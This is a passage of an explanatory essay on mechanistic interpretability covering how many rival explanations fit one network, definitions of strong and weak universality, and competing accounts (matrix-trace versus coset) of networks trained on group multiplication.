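# Strong and weak universality, and how alike two neural networks' mechanisms must be for recurrence to count as evidence

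## Features, circuits and why one network can have several explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Training adjusts many numbers in the network until its outputs come out right. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers have to reconstruct it by experiment.

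Experiments on a network often fit more than one explanation of how it works. Two teams can study the same network and propose contradictory procedures that both pass all the field's usual tests. One proposed solution is to train more networks and see which procedure recurs. Whether this helps depends on how similar separately trained networks are internally, which researchers discuss as universality. It also depends on what we count as the same procedure in two networks that share no parts.

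### Some vocabulary

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result, called its activation. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 for a photograph of a wall and 4 for a photograph of a wheel. Activations vary with the input, but the weights are fixed once training ends.

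A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in the space of activations, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes the direction is a single neuron. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. But the same network also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so one cannot simply read features off individual neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize researchers for using "feature" to mean both a property in the world and the network's internal representation of it. This distinction matters when comparing two networks, because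 both can represent curves but use quite different neurons to do it.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network (some of its components and the connections between them) that carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example in language models is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. It uses two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Suppose the name "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now ends with "D". One head has recorded that "urs" followed "D" the last time, and the other uses that record to raise the score of "urs" as the next fragment.

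Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. The crudest method is ablation, which means switching the component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and checking whether the model still answers "Paris". Ablation can show that the network relies on a component, but not what information the component carries. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) zeroed twelve neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, while it answered questions about capital cities. The model's margin in favour of the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the same twelve activations with their values from other capital-city questions, the margin barely changed. The neurons had been producing a nearly constant signal that the rest of the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that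 they carried anything specific to Paris.

His second test is close to the interchange intervention, the most important tool for what follows. This intervention replaces an internal value that the network computed on one input with the value it computed on another, and checks whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. For example, suppose we run a model on "The capital city of France is" and on the same sentence about Italy, saving the activations each time. We then repeat the France run, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the Italy run. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that component was carrying information about which country the sentence named.

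The last term is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Networks trained with different seeds are independently initialised, even when everything else about their training is identical. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied language models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in seed. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the correct next word is the other name, "Mary". All the models were nearly perfect at the task, but with one strict threshold for what counts as carrying the answer, some needed two attention heads and others needed three.

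### An explanation says what and where

A mechanistic explanation identifies both the algorithm that produces a behaviour and the parts of the network that carry out each step. Together, these make up the mechanism in the full sense. "The model copies from earlier in the text" describes only the algorithm, and "these twelve neurons matter" gives only a location.

A hand-built network that computes XOR shows how one of the two halves can hold without the other. XOR returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. The network has two hidden neurons, Left and Right. Left adds the inputs. Right doubles their sum, subtracts one, and turns any negative result into zero. The output is three times Left minus two times Right, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

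| x | y | Left | Right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To describe this in terms of logic gates, one has to decide which activations count as "on". If Left is on from 1 upwards and Right is on only at 3, then Left computes OR, Right computes AND, and XOR is "OR and not AND". But if Left is on only at 2 and Right is on from 1 upwards, then Left computes AND and Right computes OR. Under both choices, every gate has the correct value on every input. The two explanations agree about the algorithm and about which neurons matter, but disagree about which neuron computes OR and which computes AND.

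An interchange intervention distinguishes between the two explanations here. Suppose we run the network on x = 1, y = 1, but give Left the activation it has when both inputs are 0. The output becomes 0 − 6 = −6, which is off. If Left computes OR, the swap turned OR off, so the output should be off, as it is. If Left computes AND, the swap turned AND off and left OR on, so the output should have been on. The explanation on which Left computes OR also correctly predicts the result of every other possible swap in this network. Both explanations passed the weaker test, but only one passed the stronger test. Ideally, this would always happen.

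### Méloux and colleagues count the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation passes once the behaviour and the criteria are fixed. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data could only have come from one setting of its parameters. Explanations are non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations of one network all pass the accepted tests.

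Nobody could list every candidate explanation for a large model, so the researchers trained tiny multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of layered network, on Boolean functions and checked every candidate. The paper's main network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched the network in two ways, both common in the field. In the where-then-what strategy, researchers look for a circuit before asking what it computes. They score each candidate by its circuit error, which measures how well that part of the network replicates the behaviour. They then assign logic gates to the neurons and check that the assignment consistently matches what the neurons do, much as in the exercise with Left and Right. XOR is one of the simplest tasks a network can perform, and this network had only six neurons. Even so, the search found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly,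 with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 complete explanations in total.

The what-then-where strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for where the network implements it. Each candidate explanation is an algorithm plus an alignment map, which matches internal states of the network to variables of the algorithm. The test swaps internal states between inputs, and the score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. This test is causal and much harder to pass by luck, but 159 alignment maps passed it for the two algorithms tested on this network.

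An appendix example with a different XOR network better shows how much the causal test achieves. That network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Of 56 candidate formulas for XOR, interchange interventions ruled out 52. The test therefore narrows the explanations much further than gate-matching, which leaves tens of thousands, but four formulas still aligned causally with the network.

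Méloux and colleagues report that a network could still have several explanations when they enlarged the networks, trained them for longer, added noise or trained them on several tasks at once. The result may not, then, be just an artefact of using tiny networks on a task with two binary inputs, which has only four cases to get right and which one would expect many explanations to fit. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on Boolean tasks, reports significantly more equivalent circuits in networks with wider hidden layers. Training methods that push a network towards sparsity, which might have been expected to leave a single circuit, correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

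### Contradiction, as opposed to more or less detail

Even a count of 45,500 need not mean much disagreement between explanations. The same car engine can be described as a thing that turns petrol into motion, as four pistons and a crankshaft, or as a very large number of molecules, and these descriptions are compatible. Williams and colleagues use this point to argue against looking for the one true decomposition of a network. In biology, they note, mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, and no level is more real than the others. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks (2026)* concludes that one circuit can have many interpretations at different levels of abstraction, so anyone comparing interpretations has to choose a level first.

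Explanations that differ only in detail are compatible, because grouping steps in the finer one gives the coarser one. Two formulas for XOR are incompatible in this sense, even though they are equally detailed and always return the same answer. The first, "x or y, but not both", has the intermediate steps OR and AND. The second is "x without y, or y without x", and its intermediate steps are "x without y" and "y without x". When x = 1 and y = 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second. Grouping steps can't turn either formula into the other. If one person claims that a network computes XOR only through OR and AND, and another claims that it uses only the second formula, at least one of them is wrong.

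Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* takes its definition from Quine. An explanation is underdetermined when several mutually incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well, and we can choose between them only by adding an assumption or constraint.

Disagreements about where a network does a computation are harder to judge than disagreements about what the computation is, and almost all the evidence from larger models is about where. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a subgraph that can do the Mary-and-John task alone, with every other connection set to zero. They then searched for a second, with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each was 100% accurate. They shared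 only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the distinct connections across the two, which is close to what chance would give. The researchers conclude that a single task can run on several distinct mechanisms, and that no discovered circuit should be called the mechanism.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a similar pattern but interpreted it in nearly the opposite way. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some extractions and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Interchange interventions showed that internal states from one word-frequency band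 could replace those from another. They infer that the search procedure was sampling different subgraphs of a single computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same pipeline identified two separate mechanisms.

These two results do not strictly conflict, since the models and tasks differ and only Chen and colleagues looked for circuits with as little overlap as possible. Together they show that two different circuits are not automatically incompatible explanations, because both may be partial views of one redundant algorithm. Méloux and colleagues enumerated rival algorithms for XOR, but neither of these studies did so for a language model, and it is hard to see how anyone could. So there is good evidence that the circuit behind a behavior is not unique in realistic models, but the evidence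 that the algorithm is not unique still comes mainly from toy networks. The problem probably persists in larger models, where checking would take too much computation, though that is a guess.

### Does it matter?

In response to their result, Méloux and colleagues suggest, among other options, that the field could change what it expects of an explanation. If the purpose is to predict or control what the network will do, then an explanation that does so is good enough, even if others would do as well. This is a reasonable position for an engineer with a specific task. Williams and colleagues take a similar view, saying that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

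The weakness in judging an explanation by its predictions is that they have been checked only on the cases tried so far. Both readings of Left and Right predicted every ordinary run of the network perfectly, but the first swap showed that one was wrong. Someone who had relied on the wrong reading to control the network would have changed the wrong neuron. Méloux and colleagues also concede that non-identifiability is a problem if the goal is to understand the network rather than merely manage it.

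Their other main reply is to make the criteria stricter, either by adding stronger causal constraints or by requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test at once. The drop from 56 formulas to four suggests that this is worth doing. They leave open the possibility that stricter criteria would never reduce the number to one. Some sciences have several valid theories of the same thing, and interpretability may be one of them unless someone supplies a further constraint.

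All of these tests apply to a single network, but other networks could provide a further constraint. Suppose four formulas for XOR pass the tests in one network, and someone trains a hundred more with different seeds. Recurrence would favour one formula only if the other three turned up less often, and a test lenient enough to pass all four in the first network may well pass all four in the rest. Researchers would also need a rule for recognising a formula in a network whose neurons do not line up with the original's. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* warns that if the level of description is left open, any two networks that compute the same function count as having the same interpretation.

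## What strong and weak universality claim

The best-known claim that separately trained networks resemble each other inside comes from *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues made three speculative claims about neural networks. Two concern the features and circuits of a single network. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They compared the three to claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Modern cell theory keeps two of Schwann's three claims, but the other, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

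Olah and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from two kinds of neuron in image classifiers, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. A high-low frequency detector responds when one side of an image patch is finely detailed and the other is smooth, as often happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. They found both kinds in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which have different architectures. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of the more usual ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether most features recur in this way.

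For better evidence, in their view, researchers would need to show that the same feature forms in many models, not just features that correlate with it. A neuron for fur texture and a neuron for dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs, but they detect different things. Researchers would also need to find the same pattern of weights connecting the features in each model, because two networks could share features and still connect them differently.

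Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in one model after another. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few models especially important to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. The truth might also lie in between, with some lessons carrying over to new models and others having to be learned from scratch.

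Olah and colleagues thought research on circuits could survive if universality failed, though they likened it to studying cells in a world where every species had different organelles. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) are more worried. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they write that if universality and a related hypothesis about the shape of data were both false, there would be little hope of finding patterns common to different architectures and datasets. Rai and colleagues point out that many studies of features and circuits used toy or small language models, so without universality someone would have to investigate every larger model, and every task, separately.

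### Three ways to divide strong from weak

"Analogous" can mean anything from nearly identical to vaguely similar. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tried to make the claim more precise by splitting it in two. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that there are underlying principles to discover, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They tested both claims on small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups. They concluded in favour of the weak form and against the strong one, because all the networks used circuits from one family, but which ones they used varied with the random seed.

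The same paper introduces the general universality hypothesis as the claim that models learn *similar* features and circuits, whereas the strong form requires the *same* ones. Two networks with similar but not identical circuits would therefore confirm the general hypothesis and refute its strong form. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that a periodic table of features may exist for real tasks even if strong universality fails. In that case, the table would list the features available to networks, and each network would use some of them. This arguably fits the chemistry better, since a rock need not contain every element.

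*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) keeps the two labels but changes the conditions. Its strong hypothesis is that the same *core* features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. The word "core" makes this much easier to satisfy. Suppose every language model learned the same induction circuit and the models had nothing else in common. Strong universality would be false in Chughtai and colleagues' sense, but it could still be true in Bereska and Gavves's sense if the induction circuit counts as core. Without a rule for deciding what is core, though, a defender of the hypothesis could always dismiss a circuit that failed to recur as peripheral.

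The weak hypothesis is that models generally converge on analogous solutions that follow common principles, but the specific features and circuits vary with the seed, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It explicitly covers networks with different architectures, while the strong hypothesis covers only networks trained with similar techniques. The weak hypothesis is therefore not just a diluted version of the strong one, because it makes a looser claim about a wider range of networks.

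In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define weak universality as models converging on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if they encode these in different internal representations. Strong universality means that the representations themselves converge towards a shared canonical form. They therefore cite recurring features and circuits as support for weak universality, whereas Chughtai and colleagues would count the same features and circuits recurring in every network as strong universality.

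A hypothetical set of XOR networks shows how these definitions come apart. Suppose that every network computes OR and AND and then combines them into "OR and not AND", but that each network spreads the two values over its neurons in a different mixture. If features are directions in activation space, all the networks have the same two features, connected in the same way. That looks like strong universality as Chughtai and colleagues define it. On Barez and colleagues' definition it looks like weak universality, because one algorithm appears in several encodings. (Even this depends on how researchers measure representations, since some measures of similarity ignore certain kinds of mixing.)

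In Barez and colleagues' pair of claims, the strong form does not obviously imply the weak form, although a strong claim normally implies its weaker version. Two networks could have matching representations at one layer, with the same quantities stored in the same geometric arrangement, but use different algorithms to combine those quantities.

### The four blanks in a universality claim

Each of these definitions specifies which networks are compared, what recurs across them, how alike two instances must be to count as the same, and in what share of cases the recurrence must hold. The table lists these four parts for each definition.

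| Definition | Which networks | What recurs | Standard of sameness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Different models and tasks | Features and circuits | "Analogous" | Open |
| Chughtai and colleagues, strong | Models trained in similar ways | Features and circuits | "The same" | All |
| Chughtai and colleagues, weak | Open | Underlying principles | Open | Open |
| Bereska and Gavves, strong | Similar tasks, data and techniques | Core features and circuits | "The same" | All |
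| Bereska and Gavves, weak | Different seeds, settings and architectures | Solutions | "Analogous" | "Generally" |
| Barez and colleagues, strong | Independently trained, similar tasks | Internal representations | Close to a shared canonical form | "Tend to" |
| Barez and colleagues, weak | Independently trained, similar tasks | Algorithms or computational patterns | "Similar" | "Tend to" |

No row settles all four. The definitions are most specific about what recurs and least specific about what makes two instances the same.

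Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that researchers can only measure universality across networks that differ in some particular way. The networks might differ in the model (seed, size or architecture), the data (amount, order or content) or the training (objective, optimiser or later fine-tuning). Gurnee and colleagues changed only the seed. They assumed this was the smallest possible change, so the similarity they found would give a rough upper limit on how much to expect after larger ones.

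Which differences between networks a universality claim should cover depends on its purpose. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads. Varying the seed is enough to answer this. Someone who wants to apply a finding from a toy model to a large commercial model needs universality to hold across sizes and training data, which is a much bolder claim. The phrase "trained in similar ways" is too vague to separate these cases. It also lets someone dismiss any pair of networks with different circuits by saying that their training was not similar enough.

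Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four things that two networks might share: the outputs they produce, the steps they use to compute them, the information in their representations, and individual parts with the same specialised job. For example, two networks that sort strings correctly produce the same outputs, but one might compare neighbouring strings while the other counts how many strings belong before each one.

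Some descriptions are also too specific to be expected to recur. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, considers the claim that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a model handle noun phrases. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is almost no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same job in another model. A claim that could carry over has to describe the heads by what they do. Trott then asks in what sense two circuits in two different models do the "same thing".

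According to Gurnee and colleagues, the similarity between two components can range from formal isomorphism, where their structures match exactly, to little more than a common motif. In their own count, they called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best matches in the other models was at least 0.5 above a random baseline. They concede that no principled threshold exists.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) criticises Olah and colleagues' hypothesis for lacking an operational specification (a procedure that would settle whether it holds) and proposes one. Two networks have the same features if their feature directions, which otherwise disagree, line up under some rotation of one network's activation space. This standard predicts that networks should look alike when researchers compare suitably aligned activations and unlike when they compare weights. The paper's data from a two-layer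 transformer and from Pythia-70m are consistent with this prediction. Whether rotation is the right standard may depend on what one wants to infer.

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network that carried the answer, requiring interchange interventions on the set to succeed more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so the share of networks with a three-unit circuit was 63% by this measure. This share is somewhat fragile, because a network can cross the 90% threshold during training with no change in its accuracy. Circuits of equal size are also not necessarily the same circuit.

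The recurrence argument needs a mechanism's base rate, which is the share of networks that use it. This is different from the share of one network's parts that also appear in other networks. Gurnee and colleagues give a share of parts when they report that 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one model were universal. A model could have very few universal neurons even if each of them appeared in every other model. High overlap between the parts of two networks is not a measure of the base rate either.

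### Two cases the labels cannot place

Suppose researchers train 100 language models that differ only in their seed, and find the same induction circuit, identical by every test they can think of, in 40 of them. Strong universality is false for this circuit, as it would be if the circuit appeared in 99 of the models or in just one. Weak universality does not fit well either. Whether it holds depends on the other 60 models, which might use the same principle in a different form or might do something unrelated. Weak universality also treats the implementation as "somewhat arbitrary", which is an odd description of a circuit that 40 training runs arrived at independently.

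The labels also don't show how the other 60 models divide up. All 60 might share one rival circuit, which would then be more common than the original, or each might have its own. The verdict on strong universality is the same in both cases, even though they would lead to very different conclusions about recurrence as evidence. Chughtai and colleagues counted how often each available building block appeared in networks trained from 50 seeds, and found some often, some less often and one never. Reporting only that strong universality is false would leave out most of that information.

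In the second case, all 100 models contain a loosely similar circuit. An earlier attention head records something about the preceding text and a later head uses it, but what the first head records and how the second uses it differ from model to model. The general hypothesis is true, since it requires only similarity. The strong form is false if "the same" means identical and true if it means roughly alike. Weak universality seems the natural label, but it applies only if a loose resemblance amounts to a shared principle, and it may not. Any transformer that continues a repeated sequence has to carry information forward from the earlier occurrence. The architecture may simply require two heads working in succession, in which case finding them in every model shows little about what training tends to produce.

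So one circuit meets the strictest standard of similarity in a minority of networks, and the other meets a lenient standard in all of them. Strong universality requires every network to meet the strictest standard. Weak universality relaxes the standard without specifying by how much, and usually doesn't specify what share of networks must meet it. Because the standard and the share can vary separately, these two labels are not enough to describe their combinations.

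In fact, both cases could describe the same 100 networks. Imagine a score from 0 to 1 for how closely each network's circuit matches a reference circuit. Forty networks score 1 and the other sixty score between 0.5 and 0.7. If two circuits count as the same when the score is at least 0.95, the circuit recurs in 40% of networks. If a score of 0.5 is enough, it recurs in 100%. More generally, for a threshold *t* and *N* networks, the share is

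S(*t*) = (number of networks scoring at least *t*) ÷ *N*,

and it can only fall or stay level as *t* rises. One researcher could report that most seeds lack the circuit and another that every seed has it, and neither would have made a mistake. Things get messier when two researchers use different kinds of comparison, such as rotating activations and swapping internal values, because then there need not be a single scale on which one standard is stricter than the other.

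### How the verdict changes with the blanks

To extract features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) brings together two findings about autoencoders trained from different seeds. When researchers match directions one to one, the autoencoders share only part of their lists. But the directions that rarely find a match are concentrated in subspaces (the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes) that do recur, much as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Universality therefore holds for more of the list if recurring subspaces are enough than if single directions have to recur.

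Changing what counts as recurring has also helped researchers challenge an apparent counter-example to universality. In 2023, networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, seemed to have learned two distinct circuits, named Clock and Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded one trained network of each kind and compared whole groups of neurons instead of individual ones. The groups had nearly identical geometry, and the researchers concluded that the networks were no longer a counter-example. They also argue that the Clock circuit does not arise in practice, so only part of their case depends on treating the group as the unit of comparison.

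McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the confusion about universality to comparisons that ignore levels of abstraction. They write that researchers have often not said what "similar" means, and that the field lacks a clear definition of what kind of structure should be universal. To resolve this, they describe the networks at a higher level and argue that the circuits reported for modular addition are different versions of one abstract algorithm. Similarly, programmers can write the same search algorithm with different data structures and get quite different compiled code.

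A description this abstract might fit any network that computes the sums correctly. McCracken and colleagues partly guard against this by deriving a testable prediction from theirs about how the number of distinct wave patterns in a network should grow as the range of numbers gets larger. They then check the prediction in several architectures. The claim that weak universality holds does not by itself imply any such prediction.

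## Networks trained on group multiplication: a shared family of circuits and a disputed algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues based their conclusion about universality on small networks trained to multiply elements of groups. The task is convenient because mathematicians understand groups so well that researchers can list many of the circuits a network might use before looking inside it. Three teams have now analyzed such networks and given three different accounts of how they work.

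### The task, and matrices that stand for group elements

A group is a collection of operations that can be done one after another, each with an operation that undoes it. For example, turning a clock hand by whole hours gives a group with twelve elements, in which a 9-hour turn followed by a 5-hour turn has the same result as a 2-hour turn. Chughtai and colleagues focused mainly on S5, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The order of operations matters in S5. In a row of five cards, swapping the cards in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement than making the same swaps in reverse order.

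The network receives two elements, *a* and *b*, and has to output their product *ab*, which means *b* followed by *a*. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. S5 has 14,400 pairs of elements. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of them and tested on the rest. The networks memorised the training pairs early and only much later began to get unseen pairs right, so they had learned something about the group.

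The main network looks up one list of learned numbers for *a* and another for *b*. Each of its 128 hidden neurons adds a number from the first list to a number from the second and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative (an operation called ReLU). The last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of these outputs. The network never directly multiplies something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*.

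A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(*g*) to each element *g*, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). For the clock, a turn of *k* hours can be represented by the matrix that rotates the plane by θ = 30*k* degrees, with rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Rotating by 150 degrees per hour instead of 30 gives another representation of the same group. The matrices still combine correctly because twelve hours still bring the plane back to where it started.

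A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones acting side by side. S5 has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every rearrangement. The smallest of the six is the sign representation, which assigns +1 to rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices. It comes from taking the 5×5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates and removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal, which shuffling leaves unchanged. The other four have dimensions 4, 5, 5 and 6.

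### Multiply the matrices and read off the trace

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed has three steps.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply by ρ(*c*⁻¹), the matrix that undoes *c*, and take the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the score.

The third step works because the trace of these matrices is largest for the identity matrix. If *c* = *ab*, then multiplying *ab* by the inverse of *c* gives the identity.

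On the clock, let *a* = 5 and *b* = 9, so the right answer is 2. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ. For *c* = 2 no rotation is left over, so the score is 2. For *c* = 3 a rotation of 30 degrees remains, so the score is about 1.73, only 0.27 lower. The 150-degree representation adds another 2 to the score for the right answer and −1.73 to the score for *c* = 3, for totals of 4 and 0. The next-highest total is now 2, for *c* = 12 and *c* = 4. This larger margin is a reason for a network to use several representations at once. Chughtai and colleagues treat each irreducible representation as a separate circuit that a network may or may not learn.

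Their main S5 network learned the sign and standard representations. The algorithm's predicted scores from these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When the researchers replaced the logits with this approximation, the test loss (a measure of error) fell by 70%, which suggests that the remaining variance was mostly noise.

In the hidden layer, the network relies on terms in ρ(*ab*), the product that the algorithm needs, even though they account for little of the variance. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, seven belonged to sign, and two never fired. In the standard cluster, ρ(*ab*) terms made up only 11.3% of the variance, while terms that depend on ρ(*a*) alone or ρ(*b*) alone made up 39.6% and 37.1%. Removing the ρ(*ab*) terms raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from treating all 120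 answers as equally likely. Removing the other terms left the loss unchanged.

The 84.8% fit also comes from a favourable network. Another S5 seed, which learned four representations, had a fit of 39%, and networks trained on the symmetries of polygons had fits between 49% and 57%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the poor fits to the hidden layer, which can only approximate a matrix product and so adds unwanted terms to the logits. This may be right, but they proposed it to explain the poor fits and did not test it separately.

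The matrix product is the step that later caused trouble. For the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers *s* and *t* equal to +1 or −1, Chughtai and colleagues worked out exactly how the neurons multiply:

2*st* = ReLU(*s* + *t*) + ReLU(−*s* − *t*) − ReLU(*s* − *t*) − ReLU(*t* − *s*).

If both numbers are +1, for example, the first term is 2 and the rest are zero. They expected something similar for the 4×4 matrices but did not write it out.

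### One family, different members

To test universality, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: two cyclic groups like the clock, with 113 and 118 elements; the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides; S5; S6; and A5, the even permutations in S5. They trained both the simple network and a one-layer transformer on each group, from four seeds each. They also trained the simple network on S5 from 50 seeds.

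For every group, the representations a network learned explained at least 93% of its input and output weights on average. The ρ(*ab*) terms made up 8% to 17% of the variance in the hidden neurons, and removing them always badly damaged performance. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all the networks ran the algorithm they had proposed, and this is their case for weak universality.

The networks differed in which representations they learned. The cyclic group with 113 elements has 56 possible rotation speeds. The four simple networks trained on it used 13, 11, 15 and 10 of them, and no speed was used by all four. Among the 50 S5 networks, the sign and standard representations were the most common. The other 4-dimensional representation and the two 5-dimensional ones appeared less often, at about equal rates, and the 6-dimensional one never appeared. Networks most commonly learned two representations,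 but some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer than the simple networks, despite having more parameters.

These tallies count a representation as learned if its predicted scores had a correlation above 0.005 with the logits. That threshold is low, so some of the listed representations may contribute very little.

Chughtai and colleagues also considered whether networks always learn the simplest representations available, which would make the choice predictable and preserve strong universality. They had expected lower-dimensional representations to be simpler, but some networks learned 5-dimensional representations when 4-dimensional ones would have been enough. Networks also preferred the standard representation to the other 4-dimensional one, although the other gives better performance for the same total size of weights. They usually learned the sign representation first,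 but did not learn the rest in order of dimension. Simpler representations did roughly tend to be more common, so the choice isn't completely random.

The lists of rotation speeds are enough to refute strong universality, but supporting weak universality also requires correctly identifying what the networks share.

### Stander and colleagues find no matrix multiplication

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup for S5 and S6 but found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. In their account, the neurons sort rearrangements into blocks and check whether the blocks match.

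The blocks are cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five cards that leave the card in place 5 alone form a subgroup, meaning that combining any two of them gives another one in the set. The other 96 rearrangements divide into four blocks of 24, according to whether they send that card to place 1, 2, 3 or 4. The subgroup and these four blocks are the subgroup's five cosets.

One neuron that Stander and colleagues describe can be understood as checking whether *ab* moves the card in place 5 to place 1. First *b* moves this card to one of the five places, and then *a* moves the card in one of the five places to place 1. The card from place 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when those two places are the same. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. It adds the number for the place that *a* draws from and subtracts the number for the place that *b* sends to. If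 both are place 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0.

If *a* draws from place 4 instead, the total is −2 − 2 = −4, which ReLU also turns into zero, so the neuron's output is the same as for a match. A partner neuron with the signs reversed distinguishes the two cases, because it outputs 4 here. If either neuron fires, the card from place 5 cannot have gone to place 1. There are 25 such combinations of starting and final place, and together they identify the answer by elimination.

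To find out how common these neurons were, Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and compared every neuron with every subgroup (S5 has 156 and S6 has 1,455). For more than 99.2% of the neurons, the cosets of some subgroup helped to explain the neuron's values, and most of these neurons were almost perfectly constant within each coset. Matches that close are unlikely to be luck, though some looser ones could be, given how many subgroups were tested. Removing the neurons that did not fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and reduced it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

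Chughtai and colleagues had seen a hint of this. They report in an appendix that a network's input weights formed clusters corresponding to cosets of a 12-element subgroup. Different runs gave different subgroups, and the plotting method was partly random, so they were unsure whether the clusters meant anything.

### Why the same evidence fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues found, as Chughtai and colleagues had, that each network's weights concentrate on a few representations and that its logits correlate with the traces, but they argue that cosets produce both effects.

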